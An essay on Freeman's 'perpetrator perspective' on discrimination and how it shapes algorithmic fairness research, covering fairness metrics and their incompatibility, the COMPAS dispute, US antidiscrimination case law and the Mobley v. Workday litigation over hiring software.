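# The perpetrator perspective on discrimination and its influence on algorithmic fairness

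## Discrimination, protected attributes and measures of fairness

The perpetrator perspective is the view that discrimination consists of wrongful acts by particular people or institutions, and that the remedy is to find those acts and stop them. Critics argue that algorithmic fairness, the research field that tries to keep automated decisions from discriminating, adopted this view from American law. An algorithm may apply the same rule to every applicant and still pass on inequality it did not create, because the applicants come from unequal schools and neighbourhoods. A developer who looks for a fault inside the algorithm may find none, or may correct a small one and leave the applicants about as unequal as before.

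The term "perpetrator perspective" comes from the legal scholar Alan David Freeman. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978), he contrasted discrimination as a series of actions with discrimination as a set of living conditions. In *Where fairness fails* (2019), Hoffmann argued that much fairness research had only replaced the law's "bad actors" with "bad data" or "bad algorithms".

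A 2018 study by Cody Cook and colleagues, a team that included Uber employees, found that women driving for the ride-hailing platform earned 7% less per active hour than men, although the algorithm that assigns trips does not use the driver's gender. The study traced the whole gap to where people drove, how experienced they were on the platform and how fast they drove, and concluded that discrimination played no part. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion. Women tended to live in safer areas, where driving paid less, and to drive near home. They also left the platform far more often than men, and the study did not examine whether harassment by riders was one reason. On this reading, Uber's neutral algorithm turns the heavier burdens that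 society already places on women into a pay gap.

### Learning from past records

Most of the systems in this debate are predictive models. A lender, for example, builds one from its files on past borrowers. Each file pairs facts about the borrower, such as income and credit history, with a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid. A learning program searches the files for patterns that connect the facts to the label. It produces a rule that turns the facts about a new applicant into a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

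A label is often only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only whom the police arrested. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, people who behave alike in the two places have different chances of being arrested. A model that predicts arrests well will tend to score them differently, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

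A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law restricts decisions. In the United States the list varies by sector. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because of marital status or receipt of public assistance. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, explains that these traits are on the list because institutions used them to oppress people and movements fought for decades to have them added to the statutes. The list therefore reflects how groups were treated, regardless of the test a court applies to a single decision.

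Deleting a protected attribute from a dataset does not delete the information, because proxies for it may remain. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a protected attribute. The usual example is the postcode, which can correlate highly with ethnicity, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes. Many proxies are less obvious. *Classification*, also from the textbook, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such weak signals, which together let a program infer gender fairly accurately. If the original model relied on the protected attribute, a model trained without it will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining data.

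American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects women because they are women. A claimant usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means imposing an unjustified rule that burdens one group more than another, whatever the intent. For example, an employer might require all clerks to be at least six feet tall, which excludes more women than men, although the job does not require that height.

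### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for discrimination, and *Classification* sorts them into three basic kinds. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), R is the score, and Ŷ is the yes-or-no prediction made by applying the threshold to R. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z holds.

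Demographic parity holds when the rate of favourable decisions is equal across groups. With Ŷ = 1 as the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This formula does not include the true outcome, which is its main weakness as a test. A company could pass by hiring from both groups at the same rate, even if it chose carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly would then perform worse on average, and their group would acquire a bad track record.

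Equalized odds brings the outcome back in. It holds when groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first line covers people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the second covers people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, is one minus the true positive rate. The test uses Y as the standard for which prediction each person should receive. If past injustice shaped that label, equal error rates measured against it show very little about whether the model is fair.

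Calibration, in the version that applies group by group, holds when a score has the same meaning for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. *Classification* explains that ordinary training, with no fairness step, tends to produce scores that are close to calibrated for each group, provided the data allow the model to detect group membership. A model can therefore pass this test just by accurately reproducing the existing pattern.

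### Why the measures conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all of these tests. The simplest demonstration uses predictive parity, which is similar to calibration but applies to yes-or-no predictions. It holds when the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a flagged person has the outcome, is the same for every group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold.

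Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the quantities together in one equation. Take N people with base rate p. Of the pN who have the outcome, the model flags a share of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. Each correct flag brings with it, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

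FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups, but the groups have different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second are actual positives. The model then wrongly classifies as positive 100 of the 500 negatives in the first group (20%) and 40 of the 800 in the second (5%).

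| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of cases in each. Demographic parity also fails, since the model flags half of the first group and a fifth of the second. Neither disparity comes from a bug. If the developer raises the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 to match the first group's and keeps its false negative rate unchanged, wrong flags in the second group rise from 40 to 160, and only half of its flags are correct.

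Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

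The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Ben Green and Lily Hu have objected to the name "impossibility theorem" because an incompatibility between statistics is not an impossibility of fairness. That seems right, and the theorem is more useful to the critique of the perpetrator perspective when read as showing what would remove the incompatibility. Perfect prediction would remove it but is out of reach in most social settings. Equal base rates would also remove it, but a developer cannot equalise them by adjusting scores. That would require a change in people's circumstances or behaviour, or in how institutions record the outcome.

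### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict came to public notice in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial score that many American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not take race as an input. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was rearrested within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested had received a medium or high score, against 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. The opposite error favoured white defendants, since 48% of those who were rearrested had received a low score, against 28% of rearrested Black defendants.

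Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, rejected the charge of bias. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* alleges several technical errors, but mainly argues that ProPublica ignored the different base rates and that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's tables give this some support, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores were arrested again. ProPublica answered that it had itself reported a rate of about 60% for both groups, and that the problem was how the errors were distributed between them.

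One side was checking error rates and the other predictive parity. Chouldechova, working from the same records, found base rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. With that difference, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates matter. Using ProPublica's figures for all defendants together (a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37) and varying only the base rate gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black and 26% for white defendants. The difference between these rates is most of the gap ProPublica reported.

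Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year datasets, so the base rates of 51% and 39% are uncertain. They are also rates of arrest, which depend on policing as well as conduct. Neither side's test could show why the two rates differed, which is the first thing someone who thinks of discrimination as a condition of life would ask.

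### Two meanings of "individualist"

Critics sometimes call fairness research individualist. They may mean that researchers look for an individual wrongdoer, or for a faulty component to blame in the same way, which is the objection to the perpetrator perspective. The word can also suggest "individual fairness", the technical term for the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly.

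Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the rule its standard form. Somebody first has to supply a metric d(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 for how different two people x and y are with respect to the task. The system M assigns each person a probability for each possible decision, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. Fairness then requires, for every pair of people:

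D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

When D is the statistical distance between probabilities, two loan applicants who differ by 0.1 on the metric may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chances of approval. Dwork and colleagues wanted a safeguard that demographic parity lacks. A firm can meet a parity target by choosing members of a group badly, and the well-qualified members it passed over have no complaint under that measure.

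A fairness measure can be individualist in one of these senses without being individualist in the other. Demographic parity compares groups, so it is not individualist in the technical sense, yet a company can use it to find one skewed model, fix that model and treat the problem as solved. Individual fairness can take account of group disadvantage, because the metric is a choice. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they mentioned colleges that add points to the SAT scores (the American admissions test) of students from disadvantaged groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives a similar example. If a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points, it can count an applicant from A with 1500 as similar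 to an applicant from group B with 1600. It can also give more credit for an exam that someone sat in a second language.

The critique therefore applies only partly to individual fairness. It applies fully to a metric that uses unadjusted test scores, because such a metric treats unequal preparation as a difference in merit. An adjusted metric accounts for the conditions in which people live, as far as the college can estimate them, though others may dispute the estimate. But the adjustment affects only admission. It gets the applicant a place without changing the school that lowered the applicant's score by those 100 points.

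## Freeman's distinction between discriminatory acts and discriminatory conditions

Freeman argued in 1978 that American judges had mostly left conditions such as bad schooling out of their definition of discrimination because they viewed discrimination from the perpetrator's perspective.

Freeman wrote that, from the victim's perspective, racial discrimination is the condition of belonging to a permanent underclass. This condition is partly material (too few jobs, too little money, poor housing) and partly the experience of having few choices and always being seen as a member of a group rather than as an individual. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is an action, such as a manager throwing away an application because of the name on it. The focus is much more on what particular people have done to particular victims than on how the group as a whole lives.

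The two views call for different remedies. If discrimination is a condition, it lasts until the condition is gone, and ending it takes a positive effort to supply what is missing. If it is an act, a court only has to stop the act and undo its specific effects, or "neutralize" it, in Freeman's word. On the second view, a school board complies once it stops assigning pupils by race, even if every school has much the same pupils as before.

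Freeman conceded that "victim" was an odd word for a view about conditions, but he kept it to mean a current member of a group that actual perpetrators once victimised, whether or not anyone can now identify those perpetrators or their successors. Because this definition requires a history of victimisation, poverty alone is not discrimination in his sense.

### Fault, causation and the size of the remedy

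On Freeman's account, courts look for fault, which they assign to the few people who have broken a norm that everyone else supposedly shares. In the strict version, only intentional discrimination counts, meaning conduct by someone who wanted the discriminatory result. An employer whose hiring rule shuts out Black applicants can avoid liability by showing a good reason for the rule or, Freeman added, no reason at all. Carelessness is therefore a defense, whereas in accident law it is the usual ground for liability.

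The perpetrator perspective counts only the harms that a victim can prove an identified wrongdoer caused. Suppose a man loses a job because he has no diploma. He left school early because the school was bad, and he went to that school because, decades earlier, lenders would not help Black families buy homes anywhere else. The employer had no part in the earlier steps, and the lenders never met him. Freeman called this burden of proof nearly impossible. Even a victim who proves one link may win and be no better off, because other people caused the rest of the disadvantage. The causation requirement also protects people who try to discriminate if their acts have no traceable effect.

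Under the perpetrator perspective, a court may undo only the effects of the discriminatory act it has found. If a school board deliberately segregated two schools, and eight others are just as segregated because of where families live, the court may not order the board to desegregate all ten.

Freeman thought that these rules depended on a picture of society as separate individuals with no shared past. In this picture, equal opportunity would work if a few people behaved better, and once courts have dealt with those people, any remaining racial gap must reflect merit or bad luck.

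The fault requirement also creates a class of "innocents". If discrimination is the work of the guilty, everyone else can feel that the conditions don't concern them. When a remedy deprives them of something, such as a place at a medical school, they see it as punishment for an offence they did not commit. Freeman believed that this resentment explained much of the ferocity of the argument over "reverse discrimination". The resentment depends on the assumption that only wrongdoers should bear the burden of a remedy. Someone who sees discrimination as a condition can ask people to share that burden without accusing them of anything, much as taxpayers pay to repair damage from a flood they did not cause.

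Freeman concluded from this that antidiscrimination law legitimises discrimination, as his title claims. Once a court announces that it has cured the violation, the unemployment and bad housing that remain count as mere conditions. People can then attribute them to historical accident or blame those who live with them.

Freeman argues that courts left discriminatory conditions alone and that their rulings led people to accept those conditions as fair. He documents the first claim case by case but offers no comparable evidence for the second. Crenshaw (1988), in *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment*, cites a 1985 review of opinion surveys by Kluegel, who concluded that most white Americans no longer thought racism could explain the economic gap between the races. They mostly attributed it to Black people's effort, skills or values. This finding fits Freeman's account but does not show that the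 courts contributed to the belief.

### Brown and the colour-blind reading

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not segregate public schools by race. Freeman found five possible explanations of the ruling. One, the colour-blind reading, is that the states were wrong to classify children by race at all. Lawyers use the term anti-classification for the general principle that decisions should not depend on protected attributes.

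Freeman objected that this reading cannot stand on its own. If a state wants to keep Black and white children apart, sorting them by race is a rational way to do it. Condemning the sorting therefore requires condemning its purpose, and the reason to condemn that purpose is what white Americans had done to Black Americans. In a different society, ethnic classifications might oppress nobody. People who forget where the rule came from can use it against the group it was supposed to help, because it forbids race-conscious remedies as firmly as it forbids segregation. Freeman wrote that treating the two as equivalent presupposes a society in which race matters about as much as the length of people's earlobes.

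Freeman acknowledged that colour-blindness had never become the law and that the Court had several times upheld racial classifications as remedies. But he thought colour-blindness shared the main features of the perpetrator perspective, because it invalidates particular practices without repairing conditions and does not address practices that look neutral.

### Griggs and the turn to effects

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) was about such a practice. Until 1965, the company let Black employees work in only one of its five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the others. It dropped that policy when Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, was about to take effect. The same year, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of that department. New hires in the other four departments needed a diploma and satisfactory scores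 on two aptitude tests.

Under a strict perpetrator perspective, the workers would have struggled to prove discrimination. The company's old exclusion was legal at the time, so it could not count as a violation. The new requirements did not mention race, so the workers would have had to prove that the company adopted them to keep Black employees out.

The Court ruled unanimously for the workers without requiring that proof. If a requirement excludes Black applicants at a substantially higher rate, the employer has to show that it relates to job performance, and good intentions are no defence. This nearly eliminated the need to prove fault. Freeman observed that an employer now discriminated "intentionally" by continuing to use a harmful practice that it could not justify. Causation also became easier to prove, since the workers had to connect the disparity to a test or a diploma rule, not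 to anyone's motive. The ruling affected the remedy too, because a company whose hiring showed no racial disparity never had to defend its tests. That gave employers a reason to hire more Black workers before anyone sued.

In a note on the dispute over places at medical schools, Freeman suggested that a college need not defend a minority admissions programme as compensation for past wrongs. It could instead argue that its ordinary selection procedure excluded minorities disproportionately, that it could not prove the procedure rational, and that the programme offset the worst effects until the college found something better. This would also answer applicants who object to losing places when they have done nothing wrong. If the college's argument is true, the applicants whom the ordinary procedure favoured have a weak claim to have earned their places.

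Freeman called *Griggs* the closest the Court had ever come to adopting the victim perspective, but the Court did not apply the reasoning it had used in an earlier voting case, *Gaston County v. United States*. There it barred a literacy test because Black citizens had received an inferior education. Applied to jobs, that reasoning would have ruled out every test and diploma requirement until the effects of segregated schooling had worn off. The Court was unwilling to say that employers must hire people regardless of qualifications, so it examined the tests and not the schools. A test that did predict performance would remain lawful, however many Black applicants it excluded and whatever schools they had attended. Freeman says that *Griggs* rests on the assumption that a meritocracy can work. Looking at effects is therefore not the same as adopting the victim perspective, although people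 often confuse the two.

### How broad remedies let conditions in

Freeman called the years from 1965 to 1974 the "era of contradiction" because judges kept the perpetrator perspective's definition of a violation while their remedies began to address discriminatory conditions. His typical case is a school district that stops segregating by law, assigns pupils by neighbourhood, and ends up with nearly the same schools. Under that definition, the district is no longer doing anything wrong. But no judge could comfortably call those schools desegregated, so the court orders real integration and describes the order as a cure for the old violation.

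In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), the Supreme Court repeated that the violation determines the scope of the remedy. It then inferred that past segregation had helped to shape the neighbourhoods or the choice of school sites, and approved racial ratios as part of the remedy. In *Keyes* (1973), a Denver case, proof of deliberate segregation in one part of the city created a presumption that segregation elsewhere in the city was also deliberate, and the school board had to rebut it. Judges still required causation in these cases, but they presumed it in the pupils' favour.

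The arrangement was unstable, because if a court could order integration to remedy a violation that had ended years before, people in a town with identical schools but no such violation could ask why theirs were lawful. Freeman thinks the Court avoided the question by retreating. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), a lower court had concluded that Detroit's schools would be all Black within a few years unless the desegregation plan included the suburbs. The Supreme Court refused to include them because nobody had shown that discriminatory acts by the state or a school district had caused the segregation between city and suburb. Two years later it considered Pasadena, where a court-ordered plan had prevented any school from having a majority of minority pupils, but only for one year. By 1974, five of the 32 schools had Black majorities again. The Court attributed this to normal changes in where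 people lived and decided that the district had done what the law required.

### Washington v. Davis and the return of purpose

The retreat in employment came with *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Applicants for police training in the District of Columbia had to pass a test of vocabulary, reading and comprehension, and Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants. Title VII did not yet cover government employers when the case began, so the challengers relied on the Constitution. The Court held that, in addition to the failure rates, they needed direct or indirect evidence that the police used the test in order to produce a racial disparity. Without it, the police did not have to justify the test.

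This ruling repeats every element of the perpetrator perspective, including the idea that fault means discriminatory purpose. The challengers could show exactly how the test affected Black applicants, but they could not attribute the harm to a culpable actor. Without a violation there was nothing to remedy, so the court never considered the conditions behind the failure rates.

The Court added that the test would meet even the Title VII standard, because scores on it correlated with scores on another test at the end of the training course. Freeman pointed out that scores on one written test often predict scores on another, and that no evidence connected either test to police work or even to what the course taught. This is his most concrete complaint about the case, and even a reader who thinks the Constitution should forbid only purposeful discrimination could agree with it.

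*Davis* did not overrule *Griggs*. Employers could still be liable under Title VII for discriminatory effects, while constitutional claims required proof of discriminatory purpose. Freeman recognised this but thought the Court had weakened *Griggs* so much that it was no longer a serious threat. His label for the years after 1974, the "era of rationalization", therefore fits constitutional law better than employment law, where part of the effects test survived.

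He did not blame the judges. He could not regard the Court, he wrote, as separate from the society around it.

### Crenshaw's reply

Crenshaw disagreed with Freeman about why that society wanted a retreat. She is a legal scholar who later co-edited the critical race theory collection that reprinted his article. Freeman belonged to Critical Legal Studies, a movement of left-wing academics who argued that law makes existing arrangements seem natural. Crenshaw thought they were largely right but had paid too little attention to racism.

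In essays after 1978, Freeman explained the retreat through class. He argued that effective remedies would have shown poor white people that equal opportunity was a myth for them too, so the courts had to stop. Crenshaw tested this against the *Bakke* case of 1978, in which a white applicant challenged the minority admissions programme of a Californian medical school. Wealthy families also had advantages in medical school admissions, but these caused no comparable outcry. If white applicants had mainly been defending fair competition, they should have objected to both. She concluded that they were angry because minorities were getting something at their expense. The example also counts against Freeman's account of the "innocents", since it suggests that their resentment depended on who benefited as well as who had done wrong.

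Freeman convened a panel on the subject in 1979 because he was dissatisfied with how the left had dealt with it. *Race, Class, and the Contradictions of Affirmative Action*, by Freeman, Bell and McGee, records the panel. But Crenshaw quotes a book review in which Freeman wrote that there was nothing particularly radical about ending racial discrimination, since non-white people could be spread across the classes in the same proportions as white people and the class structure would survive. She replied that, conversely, a country could equalise incomes and keep its racial hierarchy.

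Crenshaw's other criticism concerns what legal rights achieved. The critics had said that people stay subordinate because they believe in the system, and that scholars should expose this belief. Crenshaw replied that force explains far more about the position of Black Americans than their own consent does. She argued that they would find it hard to believe in the national myths as much as white Americans did, because their own lives contradicted those myths. They needed leverage, and she argued that people without power usually win only those demands that use an institution's own logic against it. Civil rights protesters claimed the rights of citizens as if the country meant what it said about citizenship, and the contradiction between those statements and their treatment became so embarrassing that the government had to act. In her view, President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock because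 the legal struggle had turned into a crisis of federal authority, and he would never have sent them merely because protesters wanted Black children to have an equal education.

Crenshaw measures the gains by separating symbolic from material subordination. Symbolic subordination was the formal denial of equality to every Black person, rich or poor, through separate entrances, drinking fountains and cemeteries. Material subordination was lower pay, worse housing and a life expectancy five to six years shorter. The reforms removed most symbolic subordination in public life, and she insists that calling this "merely symbolic" is "to say a great deal". They did far less to reduce material subordination. Black median income in the late 1980s was 57% of white median income, about four percentage points lower than in the early 1970s. She also accepts that the reforms made the remaining gap look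 fair. Her diagnosis is therefore close to Freeman's, but she advises people to keep using rights while recognizing their drawbacks.

This reply is a stronger objection to Freeman's later essays than to the 1978 article. He wrote in a 1981 essay that negative criticism was the only path to "a liberated future," and Crenshaw notes that he was addressing legal scholars, not the civil rights movement. But the 1978 article says so little about what litigation achieved that a reader could conclude that suing perpetrators had been a waste of effort, and the end of legal segregation is strong evidence against that conclusion.

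Ford, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, identifies a more ordinary advantage of enforcing a law through individual claims. Because Title VII follows the model of tort law, which compensates people for private wrongs, a worker can in theory sue without waiting for officials to carry out a reform. But this kind of enforcement is chaotic and inefficient as public policy, and many people lack the time or legal knowledge to use it.

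### Whether courts could judge conditions

In *Davis* the Court gave a practical reason for requiring purpose. If unequal effects were enough, it said, judges might have to question a range of tax, welfare, regulatory and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on the poor, and therefore on the average Black citizen. Freeman said the argument would be embarrassing in a first-year law class, but it deserves a better answer, because many ordinary rules do have such effects. A sales tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, and in 1986, according to figures Crenshaw cites, 31% of Black Americans were poor, compared with 11% of white Americans. A judge who had to review every rule with an unequal racial effect would have to review sales taxes, bus fares and licence fees, with no obvious place to stop.

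The standard Freeman suggested is hard to apply. He argued that neutral-looking rules should have to be justified by proof that they would also exist in a future society with no racial hierarchy. A court can find out whether a test predicts job performance, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a society nobody has seen would use the same test.

Bagenstos developed the most serious version of this objection in *The Structural Turn and the Limits of Antidiscrimination Law* (2006). He agreed that individual remedies are inadequate for structural problems, such as unconscious bias in workplaces with loose and flexible procedures. But he argued that courts need some idea of what equality at work should look like to tell whether their workplace reforms serve the purposes of the law. He concluded that employment discrimination law is insufficient to address these problems. Someone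 could accept all of this and still hold that Freeman had described discrimination correctly, because the objection is about which institution can deal with it.

Other scholars have looked for a standard between blame and effects alone. *Harm and Fault in Discrimination Law* (2001) criticizes advocates for swinging between these extremes and turns to tort law, where fault covers much more than intention. *Bias in the Air* proposes that employers and officials should owe a duty of care not to perpetuate segregation or social hierarchy unnecessarily. Carelessness would again be a ground for liability, and having taken care would be a defence. Courts could then decide whether a defendant had taken enough care, and the duty would limit what each defendant owes. But judges would still have to decide which hierarchies are unnecessary, which raises Bagenstos's question again.

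Housing law may already go beyond the perpetrator perspective. *The Radical Fair Housing Act* argues that employment law examines only how employers match people to jobs, taking the available jobs and people's qualifications as given. On this reading, the housing statute also lets courts ask whether discrimination shaped the whole set of available homes, and whether households can obtain what they need to qualify for better ones. If that is right, Freeman was wrong to treat the perpetrator perspective as the only formal definition of a violation in American law. However, *The Radical Fair Housing Act* acknowledges that the conventional view gives "discrimination" the same meaning in the housing and employment statutes.

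On balance, the objection is a reason not to ask courts to judge conditions without further guidance. It is a poor defence of the purpose requirement, because *Griggs* had already given judges a standard based on effects, with a limit on its reach.

### The view from 1989

Freeman returned to the subject in *Antidiscrimination Law* (1990), after a run of Supreme Court decisions in 1989 that he considered the worst setback for civil rights in a single term since the nineteenth century. He was somewhat kinder to the courts' earlier record, writing that they had for a time offered a promise of liberation from caste and had secured some rights. But he argued that principles of formal equality had constrained the project from the start and were bound to reassert themselves. "Separate but equal" had given way to what he called "unequal but irrelevant". He also described many of President Reagan's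 voters as believing that discrimination was over and that any remaining racism was not their fault, much like the innocents of his first article, and he found the same views in the Court's opinions. He was writing before Congress amended Title VII in 1991.

In *The More Things Change*, Barnes (2016) found Freeman's theory nearly as relevant as when he first published it, but thought Freeman had paid too little attention to the Court's habit of looking for individual misconduct and overlooking institutional practice. The criticism is fair, but it can mislead, because a perpetrator in Freeman's sense can be an entire institution. The defendants in his main cases are a power company, several school boards and a police department. A court that examines the company's aptitude test instead of looking for a prejudiced manager has widened its search considerably, but it may still strike down the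 test, declare the violation cured and leave the applicants' schools as they were.

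## Whether discrimination law for algorithms still looks for a wrongdoer

In the United States, a job applicant can sometimes challenge a screening algorithm in court without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. To that extent, Freeman's account of the law after *Washington v. Davis* is too harsh for this field. But the applicant still has to name a defendant and show that a particular practice caused a disparity. Since April 2025, the federal government has also been abandoning claims that rest on effects alone.

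### What a rejected applicant has to show

Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, largely following *Griggs*. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. If a screening model sends 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women to an interview, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact, though courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap.

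The employer can then defend the model by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the training labels record whom managers hired in the past, high accuracy shows only that the model imitates those managers. The employer would need evidence that people with higher scores do the work better.

Even then, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. In theory, algorithms make this easier. Kim (2022) points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that several models can perform equally well on the same task and still disagree about individuals. If another model were just as accurate but selected 350 men and 330 women for interviews, the employer would still hold 680 interviews and the ratio would rise to 94%. But finding such a model requires training data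 and the means to build rival models, which applicants rarely have.

Age discrimination claims are harder to win. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the applicant cannot defeat that defence by pointing to a less harmful alternative. This affects the best-known American case about hiring algorithms, whose largest certified group so far consists of people over forty.

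### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In the *Mobley v. Workday Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin let the central claims proceed. She had to decide only whether the complaint was plausible at that stage. Workday argued that Mobley had not identified a specific practice, since its tools vary from employer to employer, but Lin thought the complaint plausibly described a common component. Mobley could not say who had been hired in his place, which would usually make a disparity hard to show, but Lin compared his record to a case in which one employer rejects a hundred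 qualified applicants with his traits. For causation, she relied on the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data.

She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. His disparate impact claim survived on the same facts. Under Freeman's strict version of the perpetrator perspective, the lack of intent would have ended the case.

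Lin also had to decide whether Mobley could sue Workday, since it was not one of the employers he had applied to. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to remove everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet is not involved in choosing whom to hire. Lin wrote that without liability for agents, employers could escape the law by handing their decisions to outside software. The ruling lets a court hold a software company responsible without finding that anyone there was prejudiced, but it does so by expanding who can count as a perpetrator.

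In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty or over so that they could join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected all of them. Workday objected that applicants differed in their qualifications and in how often employers rejected them. Lin replied that the relevant similarity was that all of them had allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. This is closer to Freeman's idea of a shared condition than a dispute over one lost job would be, although the defendant allegedly created this condition.

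Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already read the statute that way, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that it had little chance in her court because much of discrimination law would be pointless if applicants could not challenge hiring policies. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* timeline, so the disagreement between courts remains.

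The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday need not hand over the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for those tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. If companies take that advice, they will often be able to withhold evidence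 of a disparity from the applicants who have to prove it, even though the companies are best placed to find it.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest stage, two filings from 10 November 2026. Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

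One of Workday's arguments shows how much still depends on causation. The company says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The applicants were not a random sample, and the comparison may not control for the kinds of job involved. If the comparison holds up, it is good evidence that the features did not cause the rejections, so Workday can use it as a defence in this lawsuit. From the victim's perspective, it would also suggest that older applicants do badly nearly everywhere, which makes their problem bigger.

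### The federal retreat from effects

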